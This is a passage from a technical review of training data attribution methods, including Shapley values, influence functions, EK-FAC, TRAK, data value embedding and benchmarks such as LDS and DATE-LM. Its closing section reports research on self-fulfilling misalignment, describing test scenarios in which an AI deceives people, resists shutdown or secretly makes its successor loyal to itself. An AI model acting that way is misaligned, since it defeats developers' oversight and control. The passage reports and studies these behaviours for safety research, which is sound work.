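Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards through the layers of the network. For each layer and example it uses two short lists: the layer's input a, and the derivative b of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights is the table of all products of an entry of a with an entry of b. For two examples, the dot product of their tables equals

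(a₁·a₂) · (b₁·b₂)

For instance, if a₁ = (1, 2), b₁ = (3, 1), a₂ = (2, 0) and b₂ = (1, 1), the result is 2 · 4 = 8. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the results also gives 8. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but this calculation needs only 2,000 numbers per example.

A text has one pair of lists per token, so the calculation must compare every token of one text with every token of the other. For texts of T tokens, this method saves memory only in layers with more than 2T² weights, or about 2.1 million for the 1,024-token texts in the experiments. In smaller layers, forming the gradients directly takes less memory. In both cases, if the validation text is added to the training batch, one backward pass is enough to compute all the dot products, and the parameter update can reuse the same lists.

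Computing first-order values added almost nothing to training time on one GPU. Computing second-order values needs an extra backward pass and made training about half as fast. Both methods were more than 30 times faster than computing the gradients separately.

#### Results for GPT-2

The experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the Pile without its copyrighted text. To check the Taylor expansion, Wang, Mittal and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss for random subsets of a batch. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the average relative error was generally below 10% for the first-order formula and below 4% for the second-order one. At 10⁻³, the errors were below 5% and 2%. These averages exclude outliers, because relative error becomes very large when the actual change is close to zero. They are also for single updates, so they don't show whether the summed values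 predict the effect of removing an example from training.

The researchers then valued about 10 billion tokens of the Pile against its validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. When the researchers removed these texts and trained again, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. First-order values worked about equally well. Many of the removed texts were of low quality, but others may simply have been unlike the validation data. The 25% saving does not count the first run, which had to finish before the researchers knew which texts to remove. This kind of cleaning would therefore be worthwhile mainly if developers reuse the cleaned data for other models.

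The method also shows when in training each kind of text is useful. For a validation text about mathematics, papers from arXiv contributed far more than their share of the corpus. The values of general web pages were positive in the first few steps, then negative, and finally near zero. The researchers suggest that web pages teach basic grammar and general knowledge, which the model needs early on.

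In another test, GPT-4 wrote new texts on topics similar to those of three training texts. Among about 320,000 training texts, the original ranked 142nd on average by second-order value for the new text, and about 20,900th by word overlap. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that some owners deserve royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their text. The ranking supports the claim that the original contributed, but doesn't show how much money that contribution is worth.

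#### A different counterfactual

In-Run Data Shapley satisfies the Shapley axioms, but for a different utility function from the one in earlier sections. The retraining-based utility of S measures the performance of a model trained only on S. The in-run utility sums the effects of hypothetical single updates, each starting from the parameters that training on the full dataset reached at that step. If S excludes all French text, the update at step 5,000 still starts from a model that has been learning French for 4,999 steps.

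This makes the values specific to one trained model, which matters for explaining that model or dividing the income from it. The calculation is also deterministic for a given run, whereas retraining-based values vary with the random seed. But a second run with a different seed could still produce different in-run values. Wang, Mittal and colleagues recommend retraining-based values for measuring what data contributes to a learning procedure in general, and for models that don't learn through repeated updates.

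### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates the leave-one-out value from the finished model. The method comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss over n examples, where their gradients cancel out. Removing example z upsets this balance, so the parameters move until the curvature of the training loss restores it. If H now stands for the Hessian of the average training loss, the parameters move by H⁻¹g(z)/n. The loss on a test text q, whose gradient is g(q), then changes by about

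(1/n) · g(q) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

A positive result means that removing z raises the loss, so z was helpful.

The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions with high curvature, where the other examples strongly constrain the parameters, so removing one example changes little. Suppose the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, and the test gradient is (1, 2). Training examples with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) have dot products of 2 and 1 with the test gradient. With the inverse Hessian, their scores become 0.5 and 2, which reverses the ranking.

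#### Why the Hessian needs an approximation

The full Hessian of a model with m parameters has m² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of m³ operations, as *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes. GPT-2's Hessian would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and take up around 60 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

The formula also depends on assumptions that neural networks usually violate. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), developers rarely train these models to a minimum, and the loss often has flat or negatively curved directions. A flat direction makes the inverse undefined, and a negatively curved one reverses the sign of the estimated effect.

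The standard remedy, described in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), is to use the *Gauss–Newton* matrix, which omits the part of the Hessian that can produce negative curvature. Researchers then add a constant λ to each diagonal entry. This *damping* guarantees that an inverse exists, but it also changes the result. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that influence functions for neural networks then approximate the *proximal Bregman response* rather than exact leave-one-out retraining. This response is roughly how the model would adjust to the example's new weight if a penalty kept it close to its current parameters and predictions.

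#### EK-FAC

Even a damped Gauss–Newton matrix is too large to store for a language model. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, reduces it in three stages:

1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs still needs about 5.6 trillion entries.
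2. Assume that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. The matrix then becomes a *Kronecker product*, in which every entry is the product of one entry from a 768 × 768 matrix and one from a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. These two matrices have only about 10 million entries between them.
3. Keep the main directions of curvature that this product gives, but measure the amount of curvature in each direction again, using the gradients of individual examples.

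The first two stages alone are called K-FAC. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes how EK-FAC applies the inverse. EK-FAC rotates a layer's gradient so that its entries line up with the main directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back. This never requires the full matrix.

In the attention layers of a language model, two sets of weights jointly determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. An approximation that ignores their interaction loses information, so *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) treats them as one block. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from the third stage and used plain K-FAC.

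Texts with unusually large gradients can also dominate influence rankings. Researchers often prevent this by dividing by the size of the gradient, which favours texts whose gradients point in the right direction. The resulting scores are useful for ranking, but they no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

### Random projections: TRAK and LESS

Computing influence functions requires gradients for the whole training set, which are also hard to store. For a model with 410 million parameters, each example's gradient takes 1.6 gigabytes. *Random projection* replaces each gradient with perhaps 1,024 random weighted sums of its entries, which take about 4 kilobytes. Using the same weights for every gradient approximately preserves the dot products between them. For two gradients of length 1, the typical error in the dot product with k sums is about 1/√k, or 0.03 for 1,024 sums. Since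 most training texts have little to do with a given test text, errors of this size could easily hide weak influences.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. The projected gradients are the features of this smaller linear model, in which leave-one-out effects are much easier to estimate. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) describe this approach as a bridge between influence functions and methods that rely on gradient similarity. However, TRAK generally has to average its estimates over several trained models to work well, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues consider a barrier to using it on large models.

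LESS (Xia et al., 2024) selects instruction-tuning examples by ranking them on how similar their projected gradients are to those of a target task. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that LESS doesn't apply an inverse Hessian. LESS is therefore closer to TracIn than to influence functions, and high similarity doesn't establish that the model would get worse without the example. Other methods, such as TrackStar, combine projection with a curvature correction.

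### What a sum over steps misses

In-Run Data Shapley and TracIn credit an example with the immediate effect of each update that uses it. But an update also changes the parameters that all later updates start from, and later examples may add to its effect, undo it or make it unnecessary.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and three identical training examples. The loss on each example and the validation loss are both ½(θ − 1)². With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves θ half the remaining distance to 1. The table compares the exact reduction in loss at each step with the effect of skipping that step and continuing with the others. The last column gives an estimate explained below.

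| Step | θ before and after | Reduction in loss at this step | Rise in final loss without this step | Estimate by data value embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0.5 | 0.3750 | 0.0234 | 0.0156 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.0938 | 0.0234 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.75 → 0.875 | 0.0234 | 0.0234 | 0.0156 |

The first example gets 16 times as much in-run credit as the third, although skipping either one has exactly the same effect. If the first is skipped, the other two make up for most of the lost progress. The in-run values correctly divide the observed progress among the steps, but they would be a poor guide for deciding which example to leave out.

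#### Data value embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate the effect of removing an example from one particular step while keeping the rest of the run unchanged. They call this effect the *trajectory-specific leave-one-out* value. For an example z at step s of a run with T steps, the rise in the final validation loss is about

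v_T · [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) · … · (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] · ηₛg(z)

Here v_T is the validation gradient at the end of training, I is the identity matrix, and each H is the Hessian of the training loss on that step's batch. The last part, ηₛg(z), is the change that the example made to the parameters. Each factor in the square brackets describes how a later step transforms that change. In the one-parameter model, each later step halves the change, which exactly offsets the larger gradients of the earlier examples. The estimate is 0.0156 for all three because it uses only the slope of the final validation loss, not its curvature.

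Everything to the right of v_T is the example's *data value embedding*. Researchers can compute it before choosing a behaviour to explain, then get the example's influence on any test text with a single dot product.

To avoid multiplying enormous matrices, Wang, Song and colleagues replace each Hessian with products of the gradients in the batch. The embedding E(z) then follows from the embeddings of later examples:

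E(z) = ηₛ · g(z) − ηₛ · Σ over later examples z′ of (g(z′)·g(z)) · E(z′)

The calculation starts at the last step, where the sum is empty, and works backwards. If many later examples have gradients similar to g(z), they reduce z's influence. In the paper's example, an early text about quantum computing matters more if it remains one of the few on the subject than if many similar texts follow.

The method stores projected gradients during training and, like EK-FAC, treats layers as independent. For Pythia, an open model with 410 million parameters, computing the embeddings was about 16 times faster than preparing influence functions with LoGra, an efficient projection method. LoGra had to recompute the gradients of all training texts on the finished model, which takes about as much compute as another pass over the data. Both methods used about 170 gigabytes of disk space for 1% of the Pile.

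Average influence on the finished Pythia model was very high briefly at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. The researchers attribute the first peak to the very large early updates, and the later rise to recent examples having fewer successors that could replace them. When they selected training examples only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, the model did almost as well as with selection throughout.

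An influence function can't show such a pattern, because it gives identical texts the same score wherever they appear in the run. But there is a close connection between the two methods. If we keep taking gradient steps near a minimum with a fixed Hessian, the accumulated effect of giving an example more weight involves the sum

η · [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …] = H⁻¹

For a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, this is 0.1 · (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), which equals 0.5, the inverse of 2. Ma and Nyarko use this to estimate influence without inverting a matrix, by simulating a limited number of extra steps with damping. In their experiments on a small network for handwritten digits, accuracy improved quickly up to about 200 steps and then levelled off.

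### Choosing the validation data in advance

In-Run Data Shapley needs the validation text during training because it compares the training and validation gradients at each step's parameters. This works for a benchmark that developers chose beforehand, but if users discover a harmful behaviour after release, the values computed during training may be unrelated to it. Saving checkpoints and calculating gradients on them later would help, but would miss the steps in between. Influence functions and data value embeddings avoid this limitation because they use the test gradient only at the end.

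### SGD formulas and Adam

The formulas for In-Run Data Shapley and data value embedding assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Language model developers mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each parameter by

−η · m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters whose gradients are usually small therefore take relatively large steps. Suppose that √v is 1 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, and that the validation gradient is again (1, 2). The SGD formula gives an example with gradient (1, 0) a score of 1 and one with gradient (0, 0.2) a score of 0.4. After Adam's scaling, ignoring the running average of past gradients, the scores are 1 and 4.

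Both Wang teams used the SGD formulas as a stand-in for Adam and reported that they worked well in practice. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, dispute this. When they estimated retraining-based Shapley values for the same data and network, the values under SGD and Adam correlated at only 0.06. An example's value therefore depends on the optimizer even without any gradient approximation. Ding and colleagues also compared the SGD in-run formula with measured contributions under Adam, but they give correlations of both 0.11 and 0.74, so the size of the error is unclear.

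Their own version treats Adam's running averages from earlier steps as fixed and approximates the new step as a linear function of the current gradients. The examples' contributions then add up again, and a modified ghost dot-product can compute them while training runs at about 95% of its normal speed. They report that the estimated contributions have a correlation above 0.99 with the actual changes in utility. However, holding the averages fixed ignores how an example influences later steps by changing those averages.

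*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes that effect in a method that estimates the same leave-one-out value as data value embedding. The method tracks how a small change in one example's gradient affects the parameters and both running averages until the end of training. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured effect of removing an example, compared with 0.37 for the SGD formula. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example, because each step adds approximation error.

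## Testing whether a score predicts the effect of retraining

Deng and colleagues checked their estimates by leaving one example out of a single training step, repeating the rest of the run unchanged, and comparing the change in validation loss with the estimate. Other researchers leave an example out of the whole run, train on random halves of the data, or delete the examples with the highest scores. These tests make different changes to the training data, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

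### Leave-one-out retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is the natural test for influence functions, but researchers must average over many runs because training is random. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) compares the averaged result to an average treatment effect, which a clinical trial estimates for a drug.

Averaging over random seeds can take an enormous number of runs. Suppose a loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing an example changes it by 0.0001. To reduce the standard error to half the effect, researchers would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Replaying the same run from the same starting parameters, as Deng and colleagues do, avoids most of this noise, but the result then describes only that run.

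### The linear datamodeling score

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses changes large enough to measure. Let τ(i, q) be the score that a method gives training example i for a test query q. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the calculation:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for instance, uses 100 subsets that each contain half of the data.
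2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for q.
3. Predict each output by adding up τ(i, q) over the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, then average over many queries.

A *datamodel* is a function that takes a list of training examples and predicts the output of a model trained on them. The LDS measures how well a linear datamodel predicts this output when its coefficients are the attribution scores.

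Suppose a method gives training examples A, B, C and D scores of 4, 3, 1 and −2, and the output is the probability of the correct answer to a question.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| B, D | 1 | 3 | 0.45 | 3 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |

If d is the difference between the two ranks of a subset, the rank correlation is

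1 − 6 · Σd²/(M(M² − 1)) = 1 − 6 · 2/60 = 0.8

The method put the first two subsets in the wrong order, perhaps because A and B are similar and their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Since LDS depends only on ranks, a method could get a perfect score while overestimating every effect tenfold.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out that a single badly scaled score can ruin the result. If D's score were 20 instead of −2, both subsets containing D would move to the top of the predicted ranking and the correlation would drop to −0.8.

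Noise in training lowers the LDS too. If the random seed changes the outputs as much as the choice of subset does, even perfect predictions have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with the outputs of single runs, or 0.89 with averages over four runs. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) therefore trains several models on each subset, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for the remaining noise. Without either step, a low LDS may be due more to noisy training than to bad scores.

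The LDS also tests only sums of scores. Suppose four examples form two pairs of copies, and the model answers correctly only if it has seen at least one example from each pair. The four examples are equally useful, so they should have equal scores, and every subset of two has the same sum. Yet only four of these six subsets lead to a correct answer. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses a case like this to argue for nonlinear datamodels, which predict the output for a whole subset directly.

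### Removing the top examples and finding known sources

A *filter-and-retrain test* removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains, and measures how much the behaviour changes. It resembles what developers would do with the scores, and it needs far fewer runs than the LDS. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses a variant called the brittleness test, which counts how many top examples researchers have to remove before a prediction flips. One badly scaled score hardly matters when researchers remove a hundred examples. But filter-and-retrain tests give no evidence about the rest of the ranking, and their results mean little unless researchers compare them with the effect of removing the same number of examples at random.

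Retrieval tests don't require retraining. Researchers choose facts whose sources they know and check whether the method ranks those sources first. A method that does so can find relevant text, but the model might have given the same answer without that text, because it may have learned the fact elsewhere.

### DATE-LM

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, observe that even the LDS takes hundreds of retrained models, which rules it out for large ones. Their benchmark uses three practical tasks instead:

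- *Selecting training data.* Each method picks web text for a short final phase of pretraining, or conversations for fine-tuning a model on a particular exam.
- *Finding unsafe examples.* Fewer than 100 unsafe conversations are hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data includes safe replies to unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style.
- *Finding the sources of facts.* The researchers replaced some names in the training texts, such as Microsoft with Google, so that matching words would no longer be enough.

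The simple baselines include BM25, a standard search-engine formula for word overlap, and representation similarity, which compares a model's internal states for two texts. The classifiers are existing models that rate educational value or detect unsafe text. The first row of the table is for a 1-billion-parameter model, and the other rows are for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) of 1, and a random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of unsafe examples.

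| Task and measure | Random | BM25 | Representation similarity | Gradient similarity | LESS | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, average accuracy | 49.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | – | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuning data, MMLU accuracy | 60.2% | 59.5% | 61.2% | 58.4% | 60.0% | – |
| Unsafe examples, AUPRC | – | – | 0.989 | 0.567 | 0.627 | 0.827 |
| Unsafe examples among safe look-alikes, AUPRC | – | – | 0.585 | 0.442 | 0.372 | 0.817 |
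| Sources of facts, share found in the top 50 | – | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.491 | – |

No method was best on every test. For pretraining, gradient similarity used 11 times as much compute as random selection and did no better than BM25. For fine-tuning, gradient similarity and LESS did slightly worse than the average random selection on all three exams, although three random selections differed by up to 1.5 percentage points on MMLU. The safe look-alikes worsened the results of every attribution method but hardly affected the best classifiers, which suggests that the attribution methods had relied on style.

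With the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity and representation similarity were practically tied at finding the sources of facts, and the plain dot product of gradients found fewer sources than BM25. The best gradient methods did lead with both smaller models, but Jiao and colleagues overstate the results when they write that attribution consistently beat the baselines.

Methods with similar benchmark results may pick different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Rankings based on gradients, internal states and word overlap agreed little with one another, so a method that matches a more compute-intensive one on a benchmark may not be a substitute for it.

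### Fictitious facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why attribution fails. Existing benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so the researchers built CATT, a benchmark in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts that it could have learned only from their documents. Some facts were about new functions that always return the same value. Others were rules for which queue an object goes to, such as the queue for a stalled vehicle.

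The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For the functions, they also added distractors, which were documents in the same format as the test questions but about other functions. If a fact has N documents, recall is the fraction of those N that appear among the N highest-ranked documents.

On 50 facts about functions, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 cut TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well because the function names and rule words were distinctive, so the text contained information that the gradient methods missed.

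Yu and colleagues trace the failures to dilution. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the usual score averages over all of them. The loss makes this worse. If p is the probability of the correct next token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) · gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

The left side uses the ordinary training loss, and the right side uses the negative log-odds. With the ordinary loss, the tokens that the model has learned best contribute least. After fine-tuning, a model may give the token that states the fact a probability of 0.99, and the ordinary gradient is then only 1% of the log-odds gradient. For a token with probability 0.2, it is 80%.

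The remedy is to use log-odds gradients and average only the highest token scores in each document. In a test of the plain gradient dot product with 50 documents per fact plus distractors, recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.35 with only log-odds gradients, 0.30 with only top-ten token averaging, and 1.00 with both. Using both changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods.

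The researchers also ran a filter-and-retrain test on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark with real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40% with log-odds gradients, compared with 8% before the change of loss. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference, so on real facts the evidence is stronger for changing the loss than for selecting tokens. The number of tokens to keep is also hard to choose in practice, because developers don't know the true sources. The CATT questions all have one-token answers, unlike most behaviour that developers want to explain.

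### Pretraining data with known properties

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once on the full text and once without the sentences that had a certain property. The properties were four grammatical patterns, such as reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"), and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They used only test cases that the model trained on the full text got right and the other got wrong, so the missing sentences had evidently mattered.

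The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version of the test sentence minus their influence on a wrong version. They then counted how many of the top ten had the property. With the best method for each pattern, the share was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", about half for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, it was at most 35%. BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

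Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, while 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to dividing by the size of the gradient, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

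The full Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the text. Retraining without the sentences that mention both names, and without many that mention only one, eliminated only 261 of these. A retrieval benchmark would count the sentences with both names as the sources. For the remaining 400 or so facts, a method could rank every such sentence first and still fail a filter-and-retrain test. Some of these facts may have survived because the filter missed unusual wordings. The experiment also used only one random seed.

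### Different counterfactuals

A score can also disagree with a retraining test because it estimates something other than what the test measures. Li and colleagues define an influence estimate by three choices: the behaviour measured, the change to the data, and the training that follows the change. The earlier results from their clothing classifier concerned the first two. The third also matters, since the effects of one extra training step, which methods like TracIn add up, were almost uncorrelated with the effects that influence functions estimate.

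The behaviour being attributed also determines what kind of bad data a method finds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after giving some training examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. Four methods found the wrong answers with AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94 when attributing the model's output for the answer token, but 0.11 to 0.13 when attributing the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations. Gradient similarity, for example, scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with a measure based on the answer.

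No measure was best for every method. In a test on photographs, 20% of which had wrong labels, switching from the loss to the model's raw output for the correct class raised TracIn's AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered an influence function's from 0.535 to 0.421. Removing the top 10% of TracIn's ranking and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the raw output and by 1.1 with the loss.

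### Errors in trajectory-based methods

When a score and a test concern the same counterfactual, any disagreement beyond noise is error. Deng and colleagues divide the errors of trajectory-based methods into three groups. First, the formula may not match the training procedure, as when it assumes SGD but the run used AdamW. Second, the calculation may be approximate, chiefly because it treats each parameter update as linear. Third, rounding and hardware variation add a small error that no attribution method can remove.

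Their first remedy, the formula for AdamW described earlier, improved the rank correlation in all 12 comparisons they report, but the estimates were still unreliable at high learning rates. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.21 at 10⁻³. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, it was 0.67 at the lowest rate and 0.28 at the highest.

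The second remedy is to estimate each example's approximation error using only the original run. In small image classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so developers could use them to flag scores they shouldn't trust.

Third, developers can choose examples during training by predicting their effects only K steps ahead. With a larger K, the prediction captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error. In the digit experiments, the best K was 5, 10 and 25 at learning rates of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, respectively. In all four settings tested, choosing examples during training with a small or moderate K worked at least as well as choosing them based on a complete earlier run.

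### Removing one example or ten thousand

All these corrections improve estimates of what one example did in one step, but adding up the effects of single examples can still greatly underestimate the effect of deleting a large group. Suppose that 10,000 pages state the same fact, and that a model trained on m of them gives the right answer with probability m/(m + 1). Removing one page lowers the probability by about 10⁻⁸. Adding up this effect over all the pages predicts a total drop of 0.0001, but removing them all lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.

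The LDS probably wouldn't expose this mistake. A random half of the data contains about 5,000 of the pages, and a model trained on it still gives the right answer with probability 0.9998. Only a test that removes these pages specifically would show how much the answer depends on them. A method can therefore have a high LDS because it captures many small effects across the dataset, yet fail to predict the effect of deleting a specific group. A method that identifies the 100 most important examples and orders the other million at random could also have an LDS near zero and still pass a filter-and-retrain test.

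Adding up scores can also overestimate a group's effect, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out for near-duplicates.

Another problem with influence functions is that they extrapolate from an infinitesimal change in weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this extrapolation in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their predicted influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then deleted 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking or doubled its weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and using other weights didn't help.

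Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The model declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals and less often when they were answers. Both effects were substantially larger than those of rewriting random examples. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though it couldn't predict the effect of deleting them. However, rewriting doesn't test the original influence estimate, because it replaces what the model learns from the example.

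### A checklist for reported results

- Does the score measure the behaviour of interest, or a substitute such as the average loss on a whole response?
- Did the test change the data in the way developers intend to, by removing one example, a chosen group or a random half?
- Is the effect large compared with the differences between random seeds?
- Did the researchers compare the method with random removal, word overlap and an ordinary classifier?
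- In a retrieval test, did the data include duplicates and misleading look-alikes, and did anyone confirm by retraining that the retrieved text mattered?
- Did the researchers use known answers to tune the method, when developers wouldn't have them?
- Do the optimizer, learning rate and model size resemble those of the model that developers want to explain?

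## How data proportions change safety-relevant behaviour

Several teams have retrained models on altered data to see how the data affects safety-relevant behaviour. They measured whether the models choose harmful actions, know dangerous facts, write insults or refuse harmful requests. These experiments are separate from the work on proxy-model methods described earlier, which chose mixtures for other goals, such as mathematics and coding.

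### Text about AI systems

Web text contains a lot of writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. A language model trained to act as an AI assistant might learn from this text how AI assistants behave. If most of the AIs in the text deceive people or resist being switched off, the model may tend to do the same. Researchers call this hypothesis *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A model is *misaligned* if it acts against its developers' intentions.

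Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in what they read about AI. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, which included multiple-choice questions to teach the format of the later test. The four main models used the following data:

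- *Unfiltered*: the ordinary web text.
- *Filtered*: the same text without most documents about AI or about evil non-human minds such as HAL 9000. A list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating some of the remaining documents.
- *Misaligned-AI documents added*: the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI takes a harmful action.
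- *Aligned-AI documents added*: the unfiltered text plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents, which included news stories, research papers and film plots, covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles. The researchers generated no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so that they could use them to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

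| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Doing both worked about as well as adding the good examples alone.

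#### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AIs. The gap had narrowed from 36 to 25 percentage points.

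Without that instruction, the model with the aligned-AI documents became slightly more misaligned during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned users asking for harmful material, and the test, which concerned AIs deceiving people or seeking power. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the benefit of pretraining would remain if post-training covered deception and power-seeking.

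#### Adding the documents late

The researchers also tried adding the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after it. Each version used about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth of the original amount. Before post-training, later documents changed the models' choices more, in both directions. After post-training, models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time with aligned-AI documents throughout training, and 15.2% with those documents only at the very end. The strong effect of late documents fits the earlier finding that influence rises towards the end of training.

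Each full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors. Developers could use less compute by training an existing model on the documents instead, which would let them try several versions.

#### The cost in capability

After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven benchmarks, compared with 45% for the version with aligned-AI documents throughout training and 47% for both late versions. Tice and colleagues call these drops minimal, but scores on some benchmarks fell further. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55% when the documents were included throughout training. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost most of its advantage over guessing. The late versions did better on PIQA but fell from 53% to 47% on MMLU. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers had the resources for only one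 training run per condition.

#### How strong the evidence is

Every question appeared with its two answers in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first answer, would score 50%. The unfiltered model scored 45% and the model trained with misaligned-AI documents scored 51%, both close to that baseline. A model could get such a score because it has no consistent preferences, or because it strongly prefers the harmful action in some situations and the harmless one in others. The evidence that the misaligned-AI documents made the model worse is therefore weak, especially as the score did not increase on the held-out questions.

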